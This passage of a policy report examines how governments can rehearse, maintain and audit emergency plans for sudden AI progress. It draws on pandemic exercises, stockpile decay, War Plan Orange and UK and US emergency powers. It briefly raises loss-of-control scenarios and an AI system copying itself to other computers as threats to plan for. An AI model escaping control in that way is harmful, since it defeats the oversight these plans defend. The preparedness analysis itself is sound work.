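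These results are useful as a list of questions, but they are weaker evidence about which capabilities to buy, because the researchers recorded what players wished they had and did not test whether it would have helped. Two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts, and one run included no principals. RAND plans to repeat the scenario and give players some of the missing capabilities, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If those groups make better decisions than the earlier ones, that would be much stronger evidence.

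In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a biology scenario from the same series, Viral Uplift, ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' choices depended on whether they thought AI had changed biological threats fundamentally or only made existing ones worse, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Players in both scenarios put a high value on learning quickly what was happening, which is the job of the invented government's assessment team.

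Canada held a broader and less theatrical event on 26 March 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a research institute, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures for 2030 that the participants considered. In one, AI progress stalls. In another, AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but society has become fragile. The other three involve AI far beyond human ability, held by rival powers, by a single power, or by nobody.

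The main conclusion was that governments should prepare for the whole range of possible futures, including AI that matches or exceeds people within five years. Participants discussed these futures but did not rehearse decisions, so the workshop could not show whether any Canadian plan would work. The report came out in 2026, at least nine months after the meeting, even though it warns that such AI might be only one or two years away.

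### Do exercises improve performance?

In December 2019, South Korean health officials rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia. Supporters of exercises can point to the country's success against COVID-19 as one encouraging case, but a single case is not enough to tell how much the rehearsal contributed.

Few researchers have tried to measure the effect of rehearsing a plan. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* examines national and other large exercises held before 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic. It covers only exercises whose findings governments made public, so it omits any that governments kept quiet because the findings were embarrassing. Countries that rehearse and publish may also have stronger health agencies to begin with, so it is hard to tell from a comparison between countries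 whether the exercises themselves made a difference.

Small numbers also make it hard to measure whether rehearsal works. Suppose 40 per cent of health facilities miss an infectious patient, as in the drill with actors, and rehearsal cuts that to 25 per cent. Researchers would need about 150 rehearsed facilities and 150 unrehearsed ones to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing even this large improvement from random variation. A study of that size is possible for hospitals but not for national governments, which face a severe pandemic perhaps a few times in a century and have never faced a sudden leap in AI.

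Governments mostly offer participants' opinions instead. Participants can judge whether they met useful colleagues or now understand their role better, and both matter in a crisis. But their confidence is poor evidence that the response would work, because they have usually seen only their own part of it and because a well-run exercise leaves people feeling capable.

The Welsh government told the Senedd committee that its new emergency structures had led to better responses, basing this on feedback from the emergency services. The first minister added that the government had activated its crisis arrangements 31 times in 2025, mostly without the public noticing. The committee was not satisfied and wanted published measurements. This was reasonable, because responses to 31 ordinary incidents are little evidence of how the government would handle a disaster that affects the whole country at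 once.

The committee mentioned Canada's public health agency as an alternative. The agency tracks, among other things, the share of exercise objectives met, recommendations carried out and requests for help answered within the agreed time. These figures are better than opinions, but organisers can meet all their objectives by choosing easy ones, and a department can carry out a recommendation that makes no difference. Response times are harder to manipulate because they record what people did.

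Even a measured result needs repeating, because a team that fails one time in three will still pass three tests in a row about 30 per cent of the time. The main reason to hold rehearsals is therefore that they expose faults, which anyone can verify. Proof that they improve the eventual response is a much weaker reason.

### How exercises go wrong

Organisers can make an exercise easier without reducing the scale of the disaster. Cygnus used a pandemic close to the government's worst case, but it started in the seventh week, after participants would have detected and assessed the virus, so nobody had to make the first decisions with poor information. The three main days of Pegasus were three weeks apart. A member of the House of Lords objected that a real pandemic is relentless and exhausting, and the minister replied that focus groups and other methods had helped to make the exercise realistic.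 Focus groups cannot make officials tired, but organisers could have kept one small team working for three days and nights, in addition to the larger event, at little expense.

Busy ministers are also tempted to send a deputy to an exercise. That may be reasonable for a test of telephone lines, but a deputy cannot show whether the minister would close the schools or switch off an AI system that hospitals use. If the minister would refuse, the plan is not credible, and officials need to know that before they build the rest of it around that order.

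Often no one is responsible for acting on the lessons from an exercise. The introduction to the Cygnus report suggested that "the appropriate organisations" review its 22 lessons and consider whether any further action was needed. This request was too vague to hold any organisation to. The Covid-19 Inquiry later concluded, in a passage quoted by the Senedd committee, that governments had recorded many lessons from their exercises and then forgotten them or not acted on them. It thought officials had concentrated too much on running exercises and writing reports. Reviewers may also avoid blunt findings. The US National Academies list worries about legal liability and political reactions among the obstacles to useful reviews, and note that American agencies have no standard way of conducting them.

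Secrecy makes these problems worse. Public Health England finished its Cygnus report in July 2017, but the government published it only in 2020. Councils would have had to organise much of the social care and many of the burials, yet the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the lessons had been kept from local government, as Peters reported in *Lloyd*. The draft report on Crimson Contagion was marked "not to be disclosed". An enemy could exploit a published flaw in a power station's computers, but publishing a report about a shortage of mortuary space does not help a virus.

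Another member of the Lords said that local forums came out of Pegasus with a clearer idea of their roles but without funds to keep the staff they had trained. The Welsh ambulance service pointed out that the country's risk register lists more than 100 risks, and that rehearsing for all of them would take staff away from patients. A government can reduce that burden by rehearsing tasks that many crises share, such as reaching a minister at night.

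### From a lesson to a retest

The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six, an action plan listing the organisation responsible for each step. The UK government (2025) replied that reports on its largest exercises might take up to 12 months. That is slow for a pandemic plan and worse for a plan that deals with fast AI progress. Officials can, however, report each fault within a week to the person who must correct it, without waiting for the polished report.

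Scotland has designed a more useful record. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), a progress update, describes a "Lessons Matrix" with three stages. Officials identify a lesson, put it into policy and practice, and then produce evidence of change or improvement. The distinction between the second and third stages matters most, because many tracking systems would mark a lesson as complete once a department had rewritten its guidance, which is only the second stage. Officials also plan a "Cold Case" review of old reports to find unfinished lessons.

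The invented government adopts the same stages and adds a named person, a sum of money and a retest. After its first rehearsal, its record contains these entries.

| Fault | Person responsible | Money | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could reach the minister or either deputy for five hours | Head of the minister's office | None | One week | Call at 3 a.m. without warning and get an answer within 30 minutes |
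| A company's lawyers disputed the wording of the withdrawal order | Chief legal adviser | £50,000 | Three months | Serve a practice order on two companies |
| A hospital's substitute system could handle only half its patients | Director of the hospital group | £600,000 | Nine months | Run one hospital on the substitute for a day |
| The assessment team could not test two AI systems at once | Head of the assessment team | £900,000, refused | – | None, because the minister accepted the risk in writing |

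The last entry is there because a government cannot afford to correct every weakness. A minister may reasonably decide that two simultaneous leaps in AI are too unlikely to justify the cost. The signed refusal lets the next minister see that the weakness exists, and makes it easier to tell a decision not to correct it from neglect.

Someone outside the team that wrote the plan checks the record every three months and reports overdue items to the parliamentary committee that already inspects the secret part of the plan. Only this checker can close an entry, and only after a retest. The checker changes the details of the crisis for the retest and uses whoever is on duty, because staff may otherwise pass by remembering the last exercise.

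Corrections like these can be worth far more than they cost. Suppose that withdrawing an AI system requires five successive steps, from reaching the minister to starting the hospital's substitute, and that each works 90 per cent of the time. If the steps fail independently, the whole sequence works 59 per cent of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 97 per cent raises the overall rate to 86 per cent. The officials expect a working plan to avert £5 billion of damage, so if a leap in AI has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the improvement is worth about £13 million a year. It also lowers the annual chance of a leap at which the plan breaks even, from about 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

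## Keeping the plan usable while nothing happens

In the invented government, the checker can close a fault only after a retest, but a retest shows only that the step worked that day. The duty lawyer who opened the draft orders in March may have a different job by September. If no leap in AI comes for ten years, officials will have to keep the plan working through several changes of minister, while fewer people remember why the government wanted it.

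### How a dormant plan decays

Most lapses are small and unintended. If a fifth of the team leaves each year, only about a third of its original members remain after five years. Medicines and masks expire. A contract ends, or the supplier moves its factory abroad. Parliament amends a law that a draft order relies on. An assumption about what AI can do is out of date two years after someone wrote it down.

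Reorganisations can separate a plan from the people who look after it. In 2022 the British government split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which had prepared for emergencies, into a directorate for long-term resilience and a unit for running crises. In 2025 it merged the two into a single COBR Directorate, according to the progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Both changes may have been sensible, but each time people had to work out again who was responsible for what. Among AI companies, OpenAI has reportedly closed its Preparedness team.

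Small budget cuts can do disproportionate damage. A finance ministry looking for savings might cut 10 per cent from a plan nobody has used. For the invented plan, that is £2 million a year, slightly more than one of its twelve elements costs. If the plan needs all twelve, the cut could stop it from working.

Suppose that a plan has twelve necessary elements, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance every year of lapsing without anyone noticing. The chance that all twelve still work is about 54 per cent after one year (0.95^12) and about 16 per cent after three years without checks. An official who inspected a single element at that point would have an 86 per cent chance of finding it in order, and might wrongly conclude that the plan was sound.

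This calculation assumes the lapses are independent. If one cause, such as a merger of ministries, always disabled all twelve elements together, the chance that the plan still worked after a year would be 95 per cent. A real plan's chance is probably between the two figures. The 5 per cent is also invented. If each element had a 2 per cent chance of lapsing each year, the plan would have a 78 per cent chance of working after one year and 48 per cent after three. At 10 per cent, those figures would be 28 and 2 per cent.

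Without false alarms, a plan that costs the government £20 million a year and is certain to work breaks even if the event has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening each year. If the plan has a 54 per cent chance of working, that figure rises to about 0.74 per cent. If nobody checks the plan for three years, it rises to 2.5 per cent, while the yearly cost stays the same.

### Britain's influenza strategy and its masks

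The Department of Health published Britain's influenza pandemic strategy in November 2011 and never updated it. Officials recorded in November 2018 that it needed a "refresh". A year later they recorded the same need and set a target of six months. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) calls the word "refresh" a euphemism for minor changes. Three successive health secretaries were responsible for the strategy. One of them, Jeremy Hunt, held the post for almost six years and did not recall anyone advising him to update it. The Inquiry found no formal system for reviewing the document. The government had also abolished the committee of ministers that oversaw such threats.

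Ministers abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived. Its focus on influenza was a fault from the start, so keeping the same document up to date would not have been enough. But a review from first principles could have drawn on the outbreaks since 2011 of Ebola and of MERS, a deadly respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. In 2016 a British exercise on MERS recommended a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled its outbreak. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the Inquiry's volume on buying medical supplies, records that nobody completed the paper.

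The stockpile of protective equipment had also deteriorated. In January 2020 England held 3.8 million masks of the most protective type, but officials expected only 1.3 million to be in date and usable by April. Wales had none in date. In October 2019 England had held 22 per cent of its target for aprons and 24 per cent for gloves. In June 2019 advisers had recommended buying 20 million gowns. The board responsible discussed this in October and began buying in February 2020. Until then, England, Scotland and Wales had no gowns in the stockpile.

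Hallett blames a structure with too many layers. The health department set policy, one committee advised on the contents, a board monitored stock levels, a public health agency bought the stock, and a state-owned company subcontracted the storage. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, learned the stockpile's condition in detail only in February 2020, when he asked. Until then, officials had told him that Britain led the world in preparing for pandemics.

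The second line of defence was a set of contracts under which suppliers would deliver more equipment at short notice. Officials checked every six months that the suppliers could do this, then activated the contracts on 31 January 2020. The suppliers could not deliver, because other countries were trying to buy the same goods, mostly from China. Assuming that suppliers will fail independently is most dangerous in cases like this. A supplier can pass an inspection in a quiet year and still fail at the same time as all the others, because the emergency itself cuts off the supply.

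Britain's four governments later spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment, of which almost £10 billion was wasted. Better upkeep of the stockpile could not have saved all of that money. Planners had intended the stockpile to last 15 weeks and serve only hospitals, so it would have run short even if it had been full and in date.

Rotating the stock would have kept it from expiring. Most protective equipment lasts 60 months, so if a government buys its whole stock at once, it all expires together five years later. If it instead buys a sixtieth of the stock each month and passes the oldest sixtieth to hospitals, nothing expires. This works only for as much stock as hospitals normally use in 60 months. If they use 1 million masks a month, rotation can keep about 60 million fresh, and a larger reserve means paying for masks that nobody will wear. The health department now plans to rotate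 its stock, though some of its improvements may not arrive until 2030. Hallett found that the stockpiles in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were still short in September 2025, and that an order for gloves was taking a year to arrive.

### American masks and planning scenarios

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the United States government sent out from its national stockpile about 85 million N95 respirators, which are close-fitting protective masks, and never fully replaced them. The stockpile's managers had limited money and gave priority to drugs and vaccines that had no other buyers, such as those against anthrax and smallpox. In March 2020 the health department said the country had about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion respirators it would need in a severe pandemic lasting a year.

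If the 85 million had been replaced, the country would have used them up in about nine days at a rate of 3.5 billion a year. Nine days are valuable at the start of a pandemic, but the larger fault was that the stockpile had always been far too small.

America's 15 national planning scenarios went out of date in a different way. Officials wrote them in the years after the September 11 attacks. Twelve covered terrorism, including a nuclear bomb in a city, nerve gas and contaminated food, and the other three covered an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, while the government was still building its system around the scenarios. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the emphasis on terrorism significantly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters.

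The scenarios were hard to replace because states and cities used a capability list based on them to plan training and apply for federal grants. Changing a scenario meant reopening all of that work. The government didn't replace the list until 2011, when it adopted one based on a broader assessment of risks. Most of the original scenarios were still possible by then, but they were no longer a good guide to where to spend additional money.

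### Two plans that lasted

American officers began planning for a war with Japan around 1906. Their plan, called War Plan Orange after the colour code name for Japan, went through many versions over more than thirty years. Early planners wanted to send the fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines, which the United States then governed. By the mid-1930s their successors had concluded that the fleet would arrive too weak to fight, so they planned to advance in stages, capturing islands and building bases on the way. They saw that this would require supply ships, floating docks and troops trained to land on defended beaches, and the navy and marines worked on all of these before the war.

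Students at the Naval War College played out a war with Japan more than 100 times between the two world wars. They then took posts in the fleet and on planning staffs, so the plan did not depend on any one group of authors. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from the end of 1941, later told the college that nothing in the war had surprised him except the Japanese suicide attacks. That gave the college too much credit, since the attack on Pearl Harbor had surprised almost everyone.

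By December 1941 newer plans that put defeating Germany first had formally replaced Orange, but the later American advance across the central Pacific resembled it closely. The outcome in the Philippines was much worse. Under Orange, troops there were to withdraw to the Bataan peninsula and hold out for six months. In 1941 General Douglas MacArthur replaced this with a defence of the whole territory and moved supplies forward to the beaches. When that failed in December he went back to the old plan, but much of the food it depended on was now in the wrong place, and within two weeks the troops on Bataan were on half rations.

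In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea from the Middle East, and the resulting outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. The government quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards it gave regulators an emergency route for approving new diagnostic tests, so that private companies could supply them quickly. It also strengthened its disease control agency and hired more people to trace infections. In December 2019, officials held an exercise in which they imagined a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia and worked out how to test for it.

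The first real case of Covid-19 in South Korea came about a month later. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases, health officials met medical companies at a railway station in Seoul, asked them for tests and promised fast approval. Regulators approved the first test about a week later. One of the officials behind the exercise later attributed the choice of scenario to luck. The emergency approval route was deliberate, and it would have been just as useful if the exercise had been about something else.

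### Experience or design?

The obvious explanation for South Korea's success is that it had just had a frightening outbreak. Many of the same officials were still in their jobs, and ministers had seen how public anger over a badly handled epidemic could damage a government. If that is the whole explanation, it is little help to anyone planning for an event that has never happened.

But recent experience did not have the same effect elsewhere. Swine flu in 2009 turned out mild, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that it had given British governments a false sense of security. The same pandemic left the United States with a half-empty stockpile. Britain handled Ebola well and then set up a programme for dangerous infections, with four centres for airborne diseases in England that routinely provided eight beds in total. Eight beds were enough for an outbreak of the size Britain had just seen,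 but far too few for one thousands of times larger.

War Plan Orange, the US plan for a war with Japan, shows that a government can maintain a plan without a recent disaster. The two countries had never fought each other, but Japan was a visible and growing rival. The navy also wanted to keep the plan current because a possible war with Japan was its best argument for more ships. Few civilian plans have such a powerful department behind them.

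Comparisons of this kind also suffer from selection bias. War Plan Orange is famous because the war came. The same officers kept a plan for fighting the British Empire, War Plan Red, and nobody knows whether it would have worked. The evidence suggests only that a bad experience makes money and attention available for a few years, and that officials can use that time to create laws, jobs and habits that outlast the memory. South Korea did this, but the United States did not do so with its masks. No government has experienced a sudden leap in AI, so officials in the invented government have to rely mostly on the plan's design, though a smaller AI accident might give them a few months in which ministers would approve measures they would normally resist.

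### Plans that could never have worked

Some plans are unusable from the start, rather than decaying over time. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls them "fantasy documents". They reassure the public, regulators and often their own writers that an organisation can control a disaster, but they have no realistic chance of working.

Clarke arrived at the idea while studying the response to the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. In the nearby port's public library, he found that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry had a plan for a large spill and had claimed it could handle 8.4 million gallons. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, from the University of Chicago Press, gives the industry's breakdown of what would happen to 4,000 barrels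 of oil.

| Expected fate of the oil | Barrels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporates or weathers away | 400 | 10% |
| Skimmed off the water | 1,000 | 25% |
| Dispersed | 1,000 | 25% |
| Reaches the shore and is recovered | 1,500 | 37.5% |
| Never recovered | 100 | 2.5% |

The industry expected to collect 2,500 barrels, or 62.5 per cent. Clarke would count recovering 20 per cent as a success, and he writes that nobody had ever recovered that much on open water. The planners had taken figures from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to huge spills.

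Clarke's other cases include a US Postal Service plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. In his review, Mauro F. Guillén (2001) recounts that members of Congress asked who would be left to write the letters. Clarke attributes such plans to pressure on many sides, rather than simply to cynical executives trying to fool people. They arise when a regulator must have a plan before it can grant a licence, a company must supply one, and neither gains by admitting that the task is impossible. Ordinary paperwork can have a similar result. Lucien Canton, an American emergency management consultant, told the EM Forum (2013) that people who hired him to assess plans often asked only whether a plan met the required standard, not whether it would work.

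Guillén reasonably objects that Clarke never settles how much harm these documents do. In parts of the book they seem to have no effect, because the organisation carries on as before. Elsewhere they make disasters worse, because people who believe in the plan become less watchful and put less effort into prevention. Guillén suspects the second account is right but wanted better evidence. Clarke and Perrow, who studied the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, suggest that organisations that justify a risky system with an unrealistic plan have less chance to learn from their mistakes, which might explain the harm. Britain's case fits this fairly well, since confident briefings about pandemic planning gave ministers no reason to ask about masks.

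Another reply draws on Armour (2014), who argues in *Busting myths and building resilience* that the value of a plan lies in the planning behind it, not in the finished text. People who have argued over a plan know one another and have thought about the problem, and both help in a crisis the plan did not foresee. But this benefit lasts only as long as those people stay. If a fifth of them leave each year, about two-thirds of the benefit is gone after five years, and new staff have only the text.

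Reassurance can also help, as when a central bank's promise to lend stops a bank run. But savers are right to be reassured only because the central bank can keep that promise. Confidence has no effect on oil, and it would have none on an AI system that had copied itself to other computers.

Clarke accepts that realistic planning has reduced the damage in several disasters, so officials need a way to tell realistic plans from unrealistic ones. One test is to ask of each figure in a plan whether anyone has achieved it under similar conditions. In the invented plan, the claim that staff can call an AI company within an hour would pass because they have done it, but only one hospital has tried switching to a substitute system within a day, so the claim that every hospital could do so would fail. Officials should mark that figure as a guess and write down what staff should do if it proves wrong.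 *A plan for (certain) failure* (2009) goes further and recommends emergency plans that still offer guidance when part of the organisation has broken down.

Reviews written after a disaster need the same scepticism. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) argues that "lessons learned" reports are often fantasy documents too, because they are written to prove that someone in authority has done something.

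### An upkeep routine

The invented government starts by making one post, rather than one person, responsible for the whole plan, because people leave. Each outgoing holder must give the successor a signed list of what does not work. Whoever holds the post needs enough authority to get answers from other departments. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry argued that no single department can manage an emergency that affects the whole country, because the health department, for example, cannot order the interior ministry to build quarantine facilities at the border. The inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office, which works for the prime minister, to take charge. The British government has strengthened the Cabinet Office's role but kept its system of lead departments.

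The plan also needs review dates. The Inquiry recommended a thorough reassessment of the national emergency strategy at least every three years, which would have meant two or three reviews of the influenza strategy before 2020. Assumptions about AI need far more frequent review, because METR's time horizon would become about 1,000 times longer in three years at its present pace. Mengesha and colleagues propose repeating the planning process whenever a signpost agreed in advance changes, instead of waiting for a set date. Parts of a plan go out of date at different speeds, so the invented government gives each part its own review date.

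| Part of the invented plan | What makes it lapse | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Minister, deputies and contacts | People change jobs | Unannounced call every month |
| Trigger and assumptions about AI | AI improves | Every three months, and whenever a signpost changes |
| Assessment team | Trained staff leave | Test a new AI system every three months with whoever is on duty |
| Draft orders | New laws, or a company changes its structure | Lawyers sign them again every year |
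| Hospitals' substitute systems | Software updates | Run each one for a day every year |
| Contracts | They reach their end date | Start renewal a year before |

A missed review should have a consequence. Patrick Vallance, the British government's former chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that critical documents ought to carry an expiry date, and the Inquiry agreed. Because a crisis might come the day after a plan expires, the invented government keeps expired plans available to staff. But the plan's owner must tell the parliamentary committee that it is out of date, and ministers may no longer say in public that the government has a plan. Expiry also gives officials a regular chance to drop a plan whose threat has passed, which America's planning scenarios lacked.

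Checking the plan more often is worth a surprising amount. The next table uses the same 5 per cent yearly chance of each element lapsing, and assumes that staff repair every fault as soon as a check finds it. The last column shows the average loss the plan would avert each year if a leap in AI has a 1 per cent yearly chance and a working plan would avert £5 billion of losses when one happens.

| Time between checks | Chance that all twelve work just before a check | Average chance over time | Average loss averted per year |
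|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 16% | 46% | £23m |
| One year | 54% | 75% | £37m |
| Three months | 86% | 93% | £46m |
| One month | 95% | 97% | £49m |

Moving from yearly to quarterly checks is worth about £9 million a year, and moving from quarterly to monthly adds only another £2 million or so. The invented government therefore tests its assessment team and its assumptions about AI every three months, and only telephone numbers, which are easy to test, every month. It accepts yearly checks for the draft orders and the hospitals' substitute systems, because checking them takes lawyers and hospital staff away from other work. The checks have to be unannounced, or staff will fix problems the day before. They also have to test the right thing. Britain's six-monthly supplier checks would have been more informative if officials had asked each firm what it would do when all its customers ordered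 at once.

Outsiders are more likely to ask such questions, and Britain has recently started to bring them in. The government uses its National Capabilities Assessment to judge how well it could respond to the reasonable worst cases it plans for. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time the government, with support from the Government Office for Science, set up a dedicated red team to challenge the findings. The Cabinet Office is also recruiting independent experts to examine plans for the most serious national emergencies, an approach it tested in December 2025.

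These are improvements on the years before 2020, but nobody outside government can yet tell how large they are, because the assessment is internal. In its report, the Cabinet Office says the government is dealing with the "systemic findings" but does not say what they were. The red team also worked from the government's own list of worst cases, so it might not notice an outcome missing from that list. Hallett's recommendation for the medical stockpiles is stricter. It calls for inspections to be reported to ministers at least once a year, any problem to be resolved within three months, and the reports to be published.

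The easiest way to maintain a plan is to use parts of it in ordinary work, because people notice when a phone number they call every week goes out of date. Britain's central crisis staff dealt with storms, a meningitis outbreak and a record heatwave in the year to June 2026, and each gave them practice with the people and systems they would need in a worse crisis. The Covid-19 Inquiry has also called for a standing pool of officials trained in emergency buying (Dunton 2026, *Covid Inquiry*). These officials could do normal purchasing work between emergencies.

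In the invented government, the assessment team spends most of its time advising hospitals on which AI systems to buy. This keeps its skills current and gives the finance ministry visible results for its money. It also creates a weakness, because hospitals come to depend on the advice and complain when it stops. The owner therefore pulls the whole team off its normal work for two days each year, without notice, and records how long the team takes to start testing a system.

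## What governments have prepared for faster AI progress

Real governments have prepared much less than the invented one, at least in public. What they could use tomorrow is mostly general emergency law, written for floods, epidemics or wars, plus a few powers over AI products. Other measures exist only in bills, amendments and think-tank reports, which officials can't use in an emergency.

| Government | Powers in force | What would set them off | Drafted or only proposed |
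|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | General emergency regulations | A threat of serious damage | Inspecting AI companies; orders against risky suppliers |
| United States | Export controls; voluntary early access to new models | Officials' judgement | Three proposals in Congress |
| European Union | Testing, restricting and fining providers of AI models | An expert alert or the Commission's own suspicion | – |
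| China | General emergency law with graded responses | The severity of the harm | Grades specific to AI |

None of the triggers in force measures how fast AI is improving.

### Britain

The British government has classed AI as a chronic risk since 2023, as Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reported. The Cabinet Office defines acute risks, the other category, as separate events that need an emergency response. The classification affects how much the government prepares. A lead department writes a reasonable worst case for planners for every acute risk, while officials describe trends and possible futures for a chronic one.

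The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. Its AI chapter focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and acknowledges that progress could outpace safety measures. Most of the futures it describes unfold gradually, with more disinformation, better-equipped criminals, job losses and an arms race between states. It includes no scenario for a sudden leap in AI or a loss of control. Ministers plan to publish a new edition before this Parliament ends, which could be as late as 2029.

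The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public list of acute risks, on 14 July. Defence Online (2026) counts seven additions, including cyberattacks on water supplies, police systems and data infrastructure, and reports that AI is making such attacks more sophisticated and more common. None of the seven is a loss of control over AI or a leap in its abilities. Preparing for the damage rather than the cause is sensible up to a point, since a water company that can survive a cyberattack can probably survive one planned by AI. But officials working from a cyberattack scenario would look for the criminals or government behind it, whereas the players in RAND's exercises wanted a quite different response when nobody was behind the attack.

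UK ministers have still considered this outcome. In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told an MP that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. In March a science minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the government was preparing for risks including "the possibility of very rapid progress". Neither minister named a plan, a trigger for action or the person who would decide. Both answers are on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, with Jarvis's under *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

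The UK government's broadest power to respond to an AI emergency currently comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act defines an emergency as something that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to welfare includes disruption of money, energy, communications or health services. Part 2 of the Act lets ministers make temporary laws without asking Parliament first. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) explains the three conditions, known as the triple lock: an emergency must have happened or be about to happen, the laws must be necessary and urgent, and they must be proportionate. The laws lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make them again. The department in charge of the emergency drafts them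 with the Cabinet Office, according to *The Amber Book*, the UK government's crisis manual.

An order to switch off an AI system in a British data centre could probably meet those conditions once the system was threatening hospitals. A sudden improvement in AI would meet them less easily, because it does no damage in itself and the evidence of danger might come from a foreign company's private tests. No government has ever used Part 2, so ministers would have no experience to draw on. The Cabinet Office tells planners not to assume that these powers will be available, so a written AI plan that relied on them would go against official guidance. The 30-day limit could also matter, because at ten times today's pace AI would make ten months' worth of progress in that time.

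The government is reviewing the Act. It asked for comments between 14 July and 4 October 2026, particularly on local emergency forums, the role of mayors and whether to bring national departments under the Act. AI was not one of its priorities, but the review will consider a recommendation from the Covid-19 Inquiry that could be useful for AI. Ministers would use Part 2 in the first weeks of a serious emergency, while Parliament passed a more specific law. If a law for AI emergencies had already been drafted, ministers would need to rely on Part 2 for much less time.

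Some British legislators want emergency powers specifically for AI. In a June 2026 debate, an MP complained that Britain could not "pull the plug" on data centres during an AI emergency and proposed a last-resort power to do so (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, Kelly reported in September (*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The government rejected the idea because blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still get or build the same thing elsewhere, according to Slashdot's summary of a BBC report (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

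This is a good objection when anyone can download the model or the dangerous research is happening in California. It is weaker when the system runs on British computers or a few days' delay would give hospitals time to switch to substitutes.

In August 2026, UK ministers proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products or to disable equipment already installed. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) lists energy, water, transport, health and data centres among those sectors. The powers are aimed at risky technology suppliers, but if an AI company counted as one, a minister could use them to shut off its products in the sectors where a shutdown matters most.

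An amendment of 19 October deals directly with AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) appears to discuss the same clause, and says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Ministers may find it hard to enforce that against a company with no staff or computers in Britain.

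These amendments answer part of a criticism from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, which reported in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to respond to a disaster involving AI. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". The report made 34 proposals, including emergency powers to demand information from AI companies and to restrict public access to their models. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* explains that the Centre modelled its framework on Britain's approach to biological security. The Centre also wanted leading AI companies to take part in regular tests of the emergency response.

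The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a *UK ASI Security Bill* aimed at the cause of fast AI progress. The bill would require ministers to specify in regulations that automated AI research makes superintelligence more likely or more feasible. It isn't a government bill, and ministers have so far shown more interest in the effects of AI than in the pace of research.

Albiston Shadow, a home defence exercise planned for 2027, will be the closest Britain has to a rehearsal for faster AI progress. Defence Online reports that ministers and hundreds of officials will spend several days responding to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation. The same programme is revising the War Books, which the government last updated in 2004. At very little cost, the organisers could add a day on which the attacker turns out to be an AI system that nobody controls.

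### The United States

The American government has more influence over fast AI progress than any other, because most of the leading companies are American. Its main published strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), includes a short passage on incident response. It calls for the national standards agency to work with industry on standards and technical skills for teams that respond to AI failures, and for the federal cybersecurity agency to add AI to its incident playbooks.

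CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) called the Action Plan an ambitious foundation but still a "high-level blueprint" that left open who had the authority to carry it out. CNAS wanted officials to write contingency plans for particular AI scenarios so that they could act faster, and to prepare a way to make companies share information if voluntary sharing failed. It also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to be the single lead on AI risks across the government.

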